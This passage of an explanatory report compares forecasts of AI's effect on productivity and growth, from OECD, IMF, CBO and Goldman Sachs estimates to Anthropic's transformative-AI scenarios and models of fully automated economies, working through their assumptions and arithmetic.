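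| 5. AI with robots | 30% | With added software, plus physical tasks | 40% | No |

The first three scenarios are the main ones, and they produce the published range of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year, with the second at the top. The fifth yields more than the third or fourth, even though the fourth doubles productivity on exposed tasks in three industries. In this model, a modest gain across the whole economy raises TFP growth more than a very large gain in finance and software.

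Labour productivity rises by about half as much again as TFP, because more productive firms also invest in more equipment.

### Extending the model to other countries

For their G7 study, Filippucci and colleagues needed a comparable measure of AI adoption for seven countries whose statistical offices ask different questions about it. They count only firms that use AI in their core business, which excludes firms whose staff just occasionally draft an email with a chatbot. The British and Japanese surveys were missing or too different from the others, so they predicted adoption in those countries from skills, digital infrastructure and mix of industries.

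It then projects adoption to 2034 along S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. The slow scenario follows the spread of electricity, the medium one that of computers and the internet, and the fast one that of mobile phones. Adoption reaches 30 to about 60 per cent of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany, and 15 to 50 per cent in France, Italy and Japan.

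| Scenario | Extra labour productivity growth across the G7, points a year |
|---|---|
| Slow adoption, language models of 2023 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Medium adoption, with added software | 0.5–1.0 |
| Fast adoption, with added software | 0.8–1.3 |

Britain and the United States gain 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and Italy and Japan 0.2 to 0.8. The difference is partly due to industrial structure. The five industries most exposed to AI produce about a quarter of output in the United States, but only about 15 per cent in Japan, Italy and Germany.

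For the United States, the highest estimate is more than three times the lowest. Going from slow to fast adoption doubles the gain, and the added software multiplies it by about another 1.6. The speed of adoption, which the study bases on other technologies, therefore affects the result more than anything the study measures about AI.

The upper estimate for US TFP growth has since risen. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), which draws on the OECD's work, gives 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, divide the US economy into 65 industries and find a gain of up to 0.9 points.

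The 2026 version still uses a task gain of 30 per cent, which may be low. The average gain in the seven experiments behind it was 37 per cent, or 31 per cent without the studies of programmers. Those averages mix saved time with extra output, but a worker who needs 40 per cent less time per task can do 67 per cent more tasks in an hour. When Filippucci and colleagues convert every result to extra output, the average rises to 57 per cent, or 41 per cent without the studies of programmers. Using 41 per cent would raise the top estimate from 0.9 to about 1.2 points. But experimenters tend to choose tasks that suit AI, which is a good reason to use a figure below the average.

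Another OECD paper, *AI meets trade* (2026), adds international trade and estimates gains in real income per person across the OECD and G20 countries. A country that hardly uses AI still gains real income if it can import cheaper software and financial services, though its GDP may barely change.

### Europe, Penn Wharton and Goldman Sachs

The figure of 0.3 points a year that commentators attribute to the ECB comes from a paper that the economist Antonin Bergeaud wrote for the bank's 2024 forum in Sintra. According to Cunningham's summary, Bergeaud used GPT-4 to assess 16,937 tasks in 220 professions, applied Acemoglu's framework, and estimated that AI would raise euro-area TFP by 3.5 per cent over ten years. He then lowered the estimate to account for countries that seem poorly prepared, using an IMF index of AI readiness and a United Nations index of productive capacity. Either index alone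 reduces the gain to 3.1 per cent, and both together reduce it to 2.9 per cent. Another 0.3 points a year would be a large improvement for the euro area, where TFP grew by only 0.5 per cent a year in the previous decade, though it is small by the standards of the AI industry.

The IMF's estimate for Europe, by Florian Misch and others, starts from almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's: exposure of 19.9 per cent, adoption of 23 per cent and labour savings of 27 per cent. Its preferred scenario draws on wider evidence and gives a gain of about 1 per cent over five years. Misch and his co-authors chose five years because their framework leaves out the slower, transformative effects of a new technology. The period also affects the annual rate. Acemoglu's would almost double, to 0.13 percentage points, if firms achieved the same total gain in five years.

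In the IMF's preferred scenario, Luxembourg gains about 2 per cent and Romania less than a quarter of that, because richer countries have more office work. The IMF study also estimates that Europe would lose over 30 per cent of its gain if rules on data privacy, AI safety and professional qualifications halved exposure to AI in the work they cover. The halving is an assumption, so the estimate illustrates how much regulation could matter but provides little evidence about the effect of any actual law.

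The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses a wider measure of exposure, which covers 40 per cent of US GDP. But it assumes that the same 23 per cent of exposed work can be automated profitably, so AI takes on work worth about a tenth of the economy. Savings on that work start at 25 per cent and rise to 40 per cent over several decades. Because adoption takes time, AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then falls as fewer firms are left to adopt it.

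The Penn Wharton Budget Model and the OECD disagree about how shifts between industries will affect growth. The OECD sees them as a potential drag, because spending moves towards the industries that AI improves least. Penn Wharton projects that they will add a lasting 0.04 points a year, because the industries most exposed to AI also have the fastest underlying TFP growth and will become a larger share of the economy during the transition. Which is right depends on how much more people buy when exposed services get cheaper. Computer manufacturing followed the OECD's pattern, but legal advice or software might not.

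The investment bank Goldman Sachs published an estimate in 2023 that became a reference point for official bodies. Its economists, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, judged that AI could perform 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in the O\*NET database, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. They assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the tasks, and assist them where it could do 10 to 49 per cent. Under that assumption, AI would replace 7 per cent of US workers and assist 63 per cent. They projected that AI would raise labour productivity by about 15 per cent over ten years.

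Goldman Sachs's forecast covers the ten years after about half of businesses have adopted AI. In past technology booms, adoption reached that level about 20 years after the breakthrough. If AI follows that timetable, most of the gain would fall outside the period that the OECD and Penn Wharton cover, so Goldman Sachs's forecast of almost 1.5 points and Penn Wharton's of 0.15 could both be correct.

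### When an assumption becomes an estimate

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) took its assumed 1.5 points a year from other forecasts. Iñaki Aldasoro and his co-authors cite estimates from 0.5 to 1.5 points and use the highest, based on Goldman Sachs and on Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Listing the BIS figure beside those two as a third estimate therefore counts the same evidence again. Cunningham records both the assumption and its origin.

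In the BIS paper's analysis, the same rise in aggregate productivity increases output twice as much when AI improves consumer-goods industries as when it improves investment-goods industries. The effect on inflation also depends on whether people expect the gains. Households that expect to be richer may start spending before firms can produce more, which pushes prices up. If the gains are unexpected, the extra supply comes first.

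Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) reports that the Trump administration and Kevin Warsh, then its nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, used an expected AI productivity boost to argue for lower interest rates. But the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the non-partisan agency that forecasts the economy and the budget for Congress, expects a rise in TFP growth to raise interest rates by roughly the same number of percentage points in the long run.

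### What official outlooks build in

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects real GDP to grow by an average of 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). AI accounts for very little of this growth. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that CBO adds 0.1 percentage points a year for AI to total factor productivity growth in private non-farm businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the economy.

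Bove (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* that output in 2036 is then 1 per cent higher than it would be without AI. This is consistent with Dynan and colleagues' calculation that an extra half point of TFP growth would raise GDP by about 5 per cent after a decade, once firms have invested more in response. By the same ratio, an extra tenth of a point should raise GDP by about 1 per cent.

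CBO's 1.8 per cent growth forecast already includes the tenth of a point it attributes to AI. Including AI hardly changes the forecast because lower immigration and an ageing population slow the growth of the labour force. CBO treats AI as one of the factors that offset this slowdown.

Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy* describes CBO's reasoning. CBO counts the effects of generative AI applications "currently in production" and expects them to build gradually because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. It acknowledges that AI might instead speed up the creation of new products. It also considers the possibility that AI will only keep innovation going at the pace of the past two decades, in which case AI would be very important to the economy without raising trend growth.

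Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director who wrote the paper with Dynan and Sheiner, told Columbia Gorge News that he would "put in a bigger boost from artificial intelligence" if he were writing a forecast now, but did not think anybody could know the right number. The Trump administration expects total growth of 3.0 per cent a year, compared with CBO's 1.8 per cent, according to AEI, a Washington think tank.

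Federal debt would rise faster than the economy even at the administration's growth figure. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, reports that preventing this would take growth of 5 to 6 per cent a year. That is only a little above the 4 to 5 per cent that Moll and Imas find reasonable, and below the average in Anthropic's extreme scenario. The growth rate that the head of CBO regards as implausible is therefore near the bottom of what many people in the AI industry expect.

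Official bodies usually study faster growth in separate scenarios. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) describes one of CBO's eight alternatives to its long-term projection. In this scenario, productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster, and federal debt reaches 113 per cent of GDP in 2055 instead of 156. Dynan and colleagues updated this exercise using the 2026 projections and assuming a less severe squeeze on government spending. They found that the extra half point would lower debt by 39 per cent of GDP after 30 years.

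Most of that improvement comes from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For instance, Social Security benefits for people who have already retired rise with prices rather than with wages. If Congress shared the gains with retirees and public services, much of the saving would disappear.

In June 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas charted a modest central forecast alongside two extreme scenarios, one in which superintelligent machines end scarcity and one in which they cause human extinction. The economists saw little evidence for giving either extreme much weight.

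### Why official forecasts stay close to trend

Some of the caution comes from the forecast's purpose. CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law, so that Congress can measure the cost of a bill against a neutral projection. A middle forecast can be moderate even when the forecaster sees a serious chance of an extreme outcome. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that growth averages 1.8 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it averages 20 per cent. The median forecast is 1.8 per cent, but the mean is 3.6 per cent. A reader who sees only the median cannot tell this forecaster from one who rules out fast growth.

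Published ranges show some of the uncertainty in these estimates. CBO estimates about a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP (before adjusting for inflation) will grow by an average of 2.7 to 5.1 per cent a year up to 2036. The range extends 1.2 points either side of its midpoint, twelve times the boost CBO assumes from AI. But there is about a one-third chance that growth will fall outside the range, which doesn't show how far above 5.1 per cent growth might go.

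The better argument for forecasting growth near the trend is historical. Dynan and colleagues cite work by the economist Charles Jones showing that US output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, even as several major technologies arrived. New inventions may have done little more than replace older sources of growth as those ran out. During the computing boom of the 1990s, information technology added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, so an official body that forecasts 0.4 to 1.3 points for AI is already comparing it with one of the best periods on record. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects on aggregate productivity so far.

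Overly optimistic forecasts can also add to the debt. If Congress cut taxes or raised spending in the expectation of an extra half point of growth that never came, the debt would rise by tens of percentage points of GDP over 30 years. If growth instead exceeds the forecast, Congress can spend the extra revenue later. This reasoning does not justify ignoring the possibility of fast growth for other purposes, such as planning for job losses, where acting too late might do more harm than preparing for growth that never comes.

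The official estimates share methods and inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most adapt Acemoglu's framework, Penn Wharton and the IMF both use his 23 per cent figure, and most of the task gains come from the same few experiments. If those inputs are too low, the estimates that use them will all be too low.

A model built on these inputs also cannot show whether growth is about to break from its trend. The OECD's scenarios hold the productivity gain on each task at 30 per cent for ten years and base adoption rates on older technologies. Even if every task were exposed and every firm used AI, a 30 per cent gain over a decade would add about 2.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or 4 points to labour productivity growth, before counting the links between industries. Filippucci and colleagues say that lasting productivity growth depends on whether AI speeds up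 innovation, which their ten-year estimates leave out.

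## From productivity to output: adding capital and automation

GDP usually rises by more than TFP because more productive firms invest in more machinery and software. If AI also takes over tasks from people, firms need still more capital, and the workers it frees can produce something else. Together, these effects can nearly triple the GDP gain from a given rise in productivity, even if AI gets no better at any task.

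### How a productivity gain draws in capital

Growth in the amount of capital per worker is called *capital deepening*. A standard accounting rule shows how it adds to GDP:

GDP growth ≈ TFP growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital + labour's share × growth in hours worked

Suppose TFP rises by 1 per cent in an economy where capital earns 40 per cent of income and labour 60 per cent. Output rises by 1 per cent, and so does the return on capital. Firms respond by adding 1 per cent more capital, which raises output by another 0.4 per cent. They then add a further 0.4 per cent of capital, which raises output by 0.16 per cent, and so on. In total, output rises by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67 per cent, and the return on capital falls back to its original level.

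*Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* gives Acemoglu's forecast as a TFP gain of 0.7 per cent and a GDP gain of 1.1 per cent. Goldman Sachs's own figure of 15 per cent already assumes that the capital stock grows to match, so scaling it up for capital growth would count that growth twice.

### What automation adds

Suppose a lawyer spends $100 worth of time reviewing a contract, and AI reduces the cost of the review to $64. If AI assists her, she can use the $36 of saved time to produce something else, so GDP rises by $36. If AI replaces her on the review, it takes $64 worth of computers and software, and she can use the full $100 of her time to produce something else, so GDP rises by $100.

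The TFP gain is $36 in both cases. The other $64 of GDP in the second case is the return on the extra capital. Automation can raise GDP far more than assistance because firms can add machines faster than they can add people. This happens only if the lawyer finds other work and someone pays for the machines.

### The Anthropic Institute's model

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put both effects into one model of the US economy. Depending on its inputs, the model can produce a result close to Acemoglu's or growth above 15 per cent a year. The paper assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios for 2030. It comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which sells AI. On the accompanying website, *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic thanks 18 economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, for comments on a draft, but it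 did not ask the outside reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

Six inputs do most of the work:

- Affected tasks are the model's version of exposure, with work weighted by pay.
- The diffusion share depends here on how often people use AI when those tasks come up, not on how many firms use it.
- The gain per task is the fall in cost each time, measured in logarithms. A gain of 0.45 means that the cost falls by 36 per cent, as in the lawyer's case, and that productivity on the task rises by 57 per cent.
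- The automated share is the part of AI use in which AI does the task outright.
- New tasks are the jobs for people that appear for each task AI takes over.
- Capital supply is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the price of renting capital rises by 1 per cent.

The starting values for mid-2026 come mostly from data. Records of how people use Claude suggest that AI affects 14 per cent of work. In Census Bureau surveys, 18 per cent of firms reported using AI in late 2025, but they used it for only some of their work, so Korinek and colleagues set the diffusion share at 10 per cent. Multiplying 14 per cent by 10 per cent gives AI a starting share of 1.4 per cent of all work. The starting gain per task, 0.30 to 0.45, is based on field trials and leading firms. An estimate from conversations with Claude is about four times as large and would mean a fivefold rise in productivity.

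The values for 2030 are assumptions, though historical evidence guides some of them, such as the number of new tasks. From 1947 to 1987, the US economy created new tasks for people about as fast as it automated old ones, and from 1987 to 2017 about half as fast. The "modest" scenario continues the more recent pattern, and the "extreme" scenario assumes no new tasks.

### The "substantial" scenario step by step

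In the middle scenario, AI affects 30 per cent of work by the start of 2030, people use it 40 per cent of the time on that work, and the gain per task is 0.45. Labour earns 60 per cent of income. The TFP gain is then:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 per cent

This is the four-factor formula with slightly different definitions. To estimate GDP, the scenario also assumes that AI automates 75 per cent of the work it does, that one new task appears for every four automated, and that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its rental price. A simplified version of the model's equations gives the following contributions.

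| What changes | Calculation | Effect on GDP (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper tasks, with enough new capital to match | 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 | +5.4 |
| Work that moves from people to machines, less new tasks | 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.75 × (1 − 0.25) | +6.8 |
| Spending that shifts back towards tasks people do | 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.054 | −2.0 |
| Capital that becomes dearer as demand for it rises | 0.5 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.045 | −1.5 |
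| Total | | +8.6 |

The first row is the 3.2 per cent TFP gain divided by labour's 60 per cent share, following the capital-deepening rule above. The third row assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so spending shifts away from the tasks that get cheaper, as in Baumol's growth disease. In the last row, 0.045 is the rise in the rental price of capital.

These are also log points, so 8.6 points equal a rise of 9 per cent. Korinek and colleagues get a lower figure, 8.3 per cent, from the full model, mainly because some displaced workers are still looking for jobs in 2030.

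In the same equations, GDP would rise by about 5 per cent if AI only assisted people and never replaced them. If the capital stock did not grow in response to AI, GDP would rise by only the 3 per cent that comes from TFP. About two-thirds of the 8.3 per cent gain therefore comes from growth in the capital stock, which is 13.8 per cent larger than it would be without AI.

### From the modest scenario to the extreme one

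The table gives the inputs and results for the start of 2030. The baseline is growth of 2 per cent a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion share | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Product of these three inputs | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.240 |
| Automated share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
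| TFP above baseline | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above baseline | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP above baseline | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

(The growth rates are logarithmic too. As an ordinary percentage, 15.4 is 16.6.)

The product of the first three inputs rises twentyfold from the modest scenario to the extreme one, and so does the GDP gain. No single input accounts for most of the increase. Affected tasks rise by a factor of 2.5, the diffusion share by a factor of 3 and the gain per task by a factor of 2.7. A forecaster who is somewhat more optimistic about all three can therefore project a much larger GDP gain.

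The modest inputs are close to Acemoglu's. A logarithmic gain of 0.30 is a saving of 26 per cent, compared with his 27 per cent. The TFP gain is also almost the same as his, but it occurs by 2030 instead of over ten years.

The MIT Stone Center has added the scenarios to its calculator and spreads each TFP gain evenly over the six years from 2024, which gives 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. The substantial scenario's 0.51 is below Aghion and Bunel's 0.68, so its large GDP gain does not depend on an unusually high productivity estimate. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, which is obscured by averaging, and in the extreme scenario TFP grows by 7.3 per cent in the final year.

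Both the speed at which AI's share of all work grows and the level it reaches matter. The share has to rise from 1.4 per cent in mid-2026 to 4 per cent in the modest scenario, 12 per cent in the substantial one and 30 per cent in the extreme one, which requires growth of about 35, 85 and 140 per cent a year respectively.

### Where the capital comes from

Capital supply is the same in all three scenarios, so the range from 1.6 to 32.4 per cent leaves out any uncertainty about it. Korinek and colleagues test other values separately:

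| Growth in capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme | Labour's share of income, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3% (main estimate) | +8.3% | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited at the current price | +10.0% | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

Assumptions about capital can therefore double the extreme GDP gain, from 21 to 43 per cent, with no change in what AI can do. The main value of 3 is half of a published long-run estimate but higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. The reason for using the higher value is that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

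This looks optimistic when the percentages are converted to dollars. In the model, the capital stock is worth about 3.5 times GDP. Without AI, that would be about $117 trillion in 2030, so the extreme scenario requires about $66 trillion of extra capital. The country would have to add capital worth more than two years of its present GDP in about three and a half years, on top of its normal investment. The substantial scenario requires about $16 trillion. Even the lowest capital supply in the table implies $39 trillion of extra capital in the extreme scenario.

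The model can produce these amounts because it contains no saving decisions and allows foreigners to provide some of the money. Falling chip prices could reduce the cost, but the model has only one kind of capital, so it cannot show by how much. A gain of 21 per cent or less seems more plausible as early as 2030 than one of 32 per cent, even if AI improves and spreads as fast as the extreme scenario assumes.

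GDP does not subtract depreciation, so some of the extra GDP also consists of output that replaces worn-out capital. At the model's depreciation rate of 5 per cent a year, replacement would take up about 30 per cent of the additional GDP in both the substantial and extreme scenarios. The proportion would be higher for computer chips, which go out of date much faster than buildings.

### Labour's share of income

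When AI takes over a task that cost $100 in wages, the wage bill falls by the full $100, even if the company saves only $5. Labour's share of income can therefore fall a lot while productivity barely improves. Two effects in the GDP calculation also change labour's share, which rises as spending shifts towards tasks people do and falls as capital becomes more expensive.

The labour share falls from 60 per cent to 59.4 in the modest scenario, 56.1 in the substantial one and 45.2 in the extreme one. The substantial scenario's fall of about four points is slightly smaller than the decline in the US labour share over the four decades after 1980.

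In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32 per cent larger, but labour gets 45 per cent of it instead of 60. Workers' total income therefore barely changes, while owners of capital receive 81 per cent more. Pay also shifts among workers. Wages end up 11.5 per cent below their baseline in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and 33.6 per cent above it in all others, because people in jobs such as construction become relatively scarce. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at its baseline would take a transfer worth about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

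The outcome for workers depends heavily on the supply of capital. In the extreme scenario, their total income would be about 17 per cent below the baseline with the lowest supply in the table, and about 17 per cent above it with an unlimited supply. Owners of scarce capital can charge more for it and take most of the gain. When capital is plentiful, competition among its owners passes the savings on to wages, even though labour's share of income is still well below 60 per cent.

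Workers can also lose if AI replaces many people without saving much money. Korinek and colleagues model this case by taking the affected tasks, diffusion and gain per task from the substantial scenario and the automation from the extreme scenario, and assuming a low supply of capital. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, but total labour income falls by 4.3 per cent of baseline GDP. Fully compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 per cent of the GDP gain.

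Labour's share of income has already fallen considerably, with little contribution from AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts a decline from 66.2 per cent of non-farm business income in late 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026. The share fell to 52.8 per cent the next quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains also predate AI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*.

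The official series covers only non-farm businesses, while the model starts from a conventional figure of 60 per cent for the whole economy, so only the change from each starting point is comparable. The official figure of 52.8 per cent is below the model's 56.1, but this does not show that the substantial scenario has already happened.

### What Americans expect

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for the project. It asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how often people would use AI, how much time it would save, how much it would do alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a new kind of job.

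The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. The hardest task was a Nobel-level discovery, which 39 per cent expected by then and 40 per cent said would never happen. When Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model, the median GDP gain was 8.6 per cent, close to the gain in the substantial scenario. A quarter of respondents gave answers that implied a gain of less than about 3 per cent, and another quarter gave answers that implied more than about 19 per cent. Anthropic gives the typical gain as 10 per cent on its website.

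The GDP result depends on how the model converts respondents' answers, since none of them forecast GDP. Employed respondents also estimated what share of their working hours would go to tasks that AI could do about as well as they could by 2030. The median answer in cognitive occupations was 27 per cent, but the same people's answers about the eight tasks implied 71 per cent. Using 27 per cent would reduce the typical GDP gain to about 3 per cent. However, the model applies answers about time savings from today's AI to 2030, when AI will probably save more. The survey is therefore weak support for the substantial scenario, though it shows that ordinary expectations about AI can imply fast growth.

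### What the model leaves out

The model calculates what the economy could produce but does not consider whether there would be enough demand to buy it. Fortune notes that large job losses would normally reduce consumer spending and cause further damage. For example, unemployed office workers might stop eating out, and restaurants would then lay off staff. Leaving out these effects could matter a great deal in the extreme scenario, where 17.9 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. The model does include the output lost while those workers look for jobs. If cognitive wages fell immediately to the level at which employers would keep everyone on, GDP would be 36.6 per cent above its baseline instead of 32.4 per cent, but those wages would be 42 per cent lower.

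Spending on data centres also raises GDP through demand while they are being built, and several reviewers wanted Anthropic to state more clearly that the model leaves this out. Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, says the model also omits political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI development.

According to Anthropic, some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. Some reviewers doubted that the occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of the elasticity of substitution range from below 1 to above 1. The choice of elasticity has little effect on GDP in the substantial scenario, where raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 in the simplified equations increases the gain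 only from 9.0 to 9.6 per cent.

More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Its research channel adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030, and new ideas in the model do not lead to better AI, so any self-improvement has to be included in the assumed gain per task. The model also leaves out further progress in machines at tasks that were already automated before 2024. Including either effect would raise the GDP gain.

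Robotics is the largest omission that could make the model's growth estimates too low. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 per cent of US workers, and not physical work such as bricklaying or bathing patients. The 15.4 per cent growth rate comes from AI spreading quickly through office work, and this growth would run out as AI approached the 62 per cent limit. Korinek and colleagues end their projections at 2030 largely because advances in robotics could change physical work after that.

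## When machines can replace nearly all labour

If machines could do both physical and office work, the economy could keep growing fast for as long as people kept building more of them. Davidson found that a wide range of growth models predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour, so the argument doesn't depend on unusual economics. However, the machines would have to be much cheaper, relative to what they produce, than today's capital.

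### Why labour limits growth now

A bakery can double its output by opening an identical second shop, with the same ovens and the same number of bakers. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy, gives the general rule that doubling every input should double output, because firms can copy what they already do. A whole country cannot copy itself this way because, although it can save up and buy twice as many ovens, it cannot buy twice as many bakers.

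If capital earns 40 per cent of income, doubling the capital stock while the workforce stays the same raises output by about 32 per cent. Doubling it again raises output by another 32 per cent, but takes twice as many new machines. Each added machine yields less than the one before, because the same number of workers is spread over more machines.

In *Transformative AI*, a speech at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) places this limit in a longer history. Before industrialisation, land was the bottleneck and labour was reproducible. In the industrial age, people could build more capital, and labour became the bottleneck. With sufficiently advanced AI and robots, people could produce more labour in the same way.

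### How fast a fully automated economy would grow

Each year a country adds what it saves to its capital and loses what wears out. Dividing both amounts by the capital stock gives:

growth in capital = saving rate ÷ capital ratio − depreciation rate

The *capital ratio* is the value of all capital divided by a year's output. In Korinek and colleagues' model of the United States, it is about 3.5. If the country saves 25 per cent of GDP and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year, capital grows by 25 ÷ 3.5 − 5, or about 2 per cent a year.

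This arithmetic applies to any economy that pays for its own investment. But in the standard model, extra capital raises output less than proportionally, so the capital ratio gradually rises and growth slows. Without new workers or better technology, growth would stop when the ratio reached 5, because saving would then be just enough to replace worn-out capital. GDP would by then be about 27 per cent above its starting point.

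When machines do all the work, twice as many machines produce twice as much. GDP therefore grows as fast as capital, and growth does not slow down. Economists call this an *AK model* because output equals a constant, A, multiplied by capital, K.

At today's ratio, a fully automated economy would therefore grow by about 2 per cent a year, roughly the baseline rate, without extra workers or new ideas. That growth would not be explosive. Growth of 20 per cent a year would require a ratio of 1, and 30 per cent would require about 0.7.

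| Capital ratio | Growth a year | Price of a machine that replaces one worker, in months of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (today) | 2.1% | 23 |
| 2.5 | 5% | 13 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 9 |
| 1 | 20% | 3 |
| 0.7 | 31% | 1.6 |

The last column is a rough calculation of how cheap machine workers would have to be. It assumes that they last as long as other capital and that firms can use more of them to save on buildings and equipment, for example by running a factory overnight. The assumed elasticity of substitution between machine workers and other capital is 1. If firms could not save on other capital at all, the ratio would stay at 3.5 or above even if machine workers were free. Growth could then exceed 2 per cent only if buildings and equipment also became cheaper.

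Besiroglu, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thinks the hardware is already cheap enough for very fast growth. According to *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, an account of his October 2025 talk at Stanford, he reasons that a data-centre chip costing about $50,000 performs roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain. If its software were as efficient as the brain, the chip could produce as much value in a year as a person does, so productive capacity could double every year.

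A doubling every year follows only if the owners reinvest everything the chips earn, the chips never wear out, and they need no other equipment. With saving of 25 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent, a ratio of 1 gives growth of 20 per cent. If the chips lost 20 per cent of their value a year instead, growth would be 5 per cent. If they lasted as long as other capital but needed buildings and equipment to work with, the method behind the table gives growth of 5.5 per cent for a machine worker that costs a year's wages. Growth could therefore be in single digits even if the claim about the chip is entirely right.

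Falling prices would raise growth in two ways. A lower capital ratio allows faster growth from then on, and while the ratio is falling, output grows faster than capital. If the ratio fell by 10 per cent a year, growth would be about 11 percentage points higher for as long as the fall lasted. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, builds a model on this idea, in which the steadily falling cost of automation makes the growth rate itself rise. A forecaster then has to choose how fast that cost will fall across the whole economy, including construction and transport as well as computing.

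### Where the saving would come from

A higher saving rate can partly make up for expensive machines. At today's capital ratio, growth of 20 per cent would require saving 88 per cent of GDP, which is not feasible. But saving could rise well above 25 per cent if automation raised the return on it. In a fully automated economy, Korinek gives the real interest rate as A minus depreciation. At a capital ratio of 1, each $100 of machines produces $100 of output a year, so their owners would earn 95 per cent a year after depreciation.

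A model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde shows the size of this effect most clearly. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that, with the same path of technology, growth reaches 11.7 per cent a year when households choose how much to save, but only 2.2 per cent when saving stays at 23 per cent. Households save more mainly because automation gives capital a larger share of income. If depreciation is 5 per cent and the capital ratio is the same in both cases, the formula implies that saving would have to rise to roughly half of GDP. Forecasters who rely on such a large change in behaviour should say so.

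Whose income pays for the investment also matters. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out that automation can undermine its own funding, because workers' savings help pay for new machines that may then reduce workers' income. They use "breakaway" for the point at which savings from capital and AI income are enough to pay for further automation.

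Reaching that point gets easier as income moves to the owners of machines. If capital earns 40 per cent of income, its owners would have to save 62.5 per cent of what they receive to fund investment worth 25 per cent of GDP on their own. If capital earns all income, they would have to save only 25 per cent. Edhan and Hellman find that this shift in income can outweigh a loss of output, so automation may finance itself even while it slightly shrinks the economy.

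### Whether doubling the machines really doubles output

An economy without workers would still need land, minerals and energy. If these are hard to expand, doubling the number of machines will less than double output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that forecasts of explosive growth are highly sensitive to how much output rises with the number of machines. Growth is steady only if output rises exactly in proportion to machines. If output rises even slightly less than that, growth eventually slows, as in the standard model, and if it rises slightly more, growth accelerates without limit.

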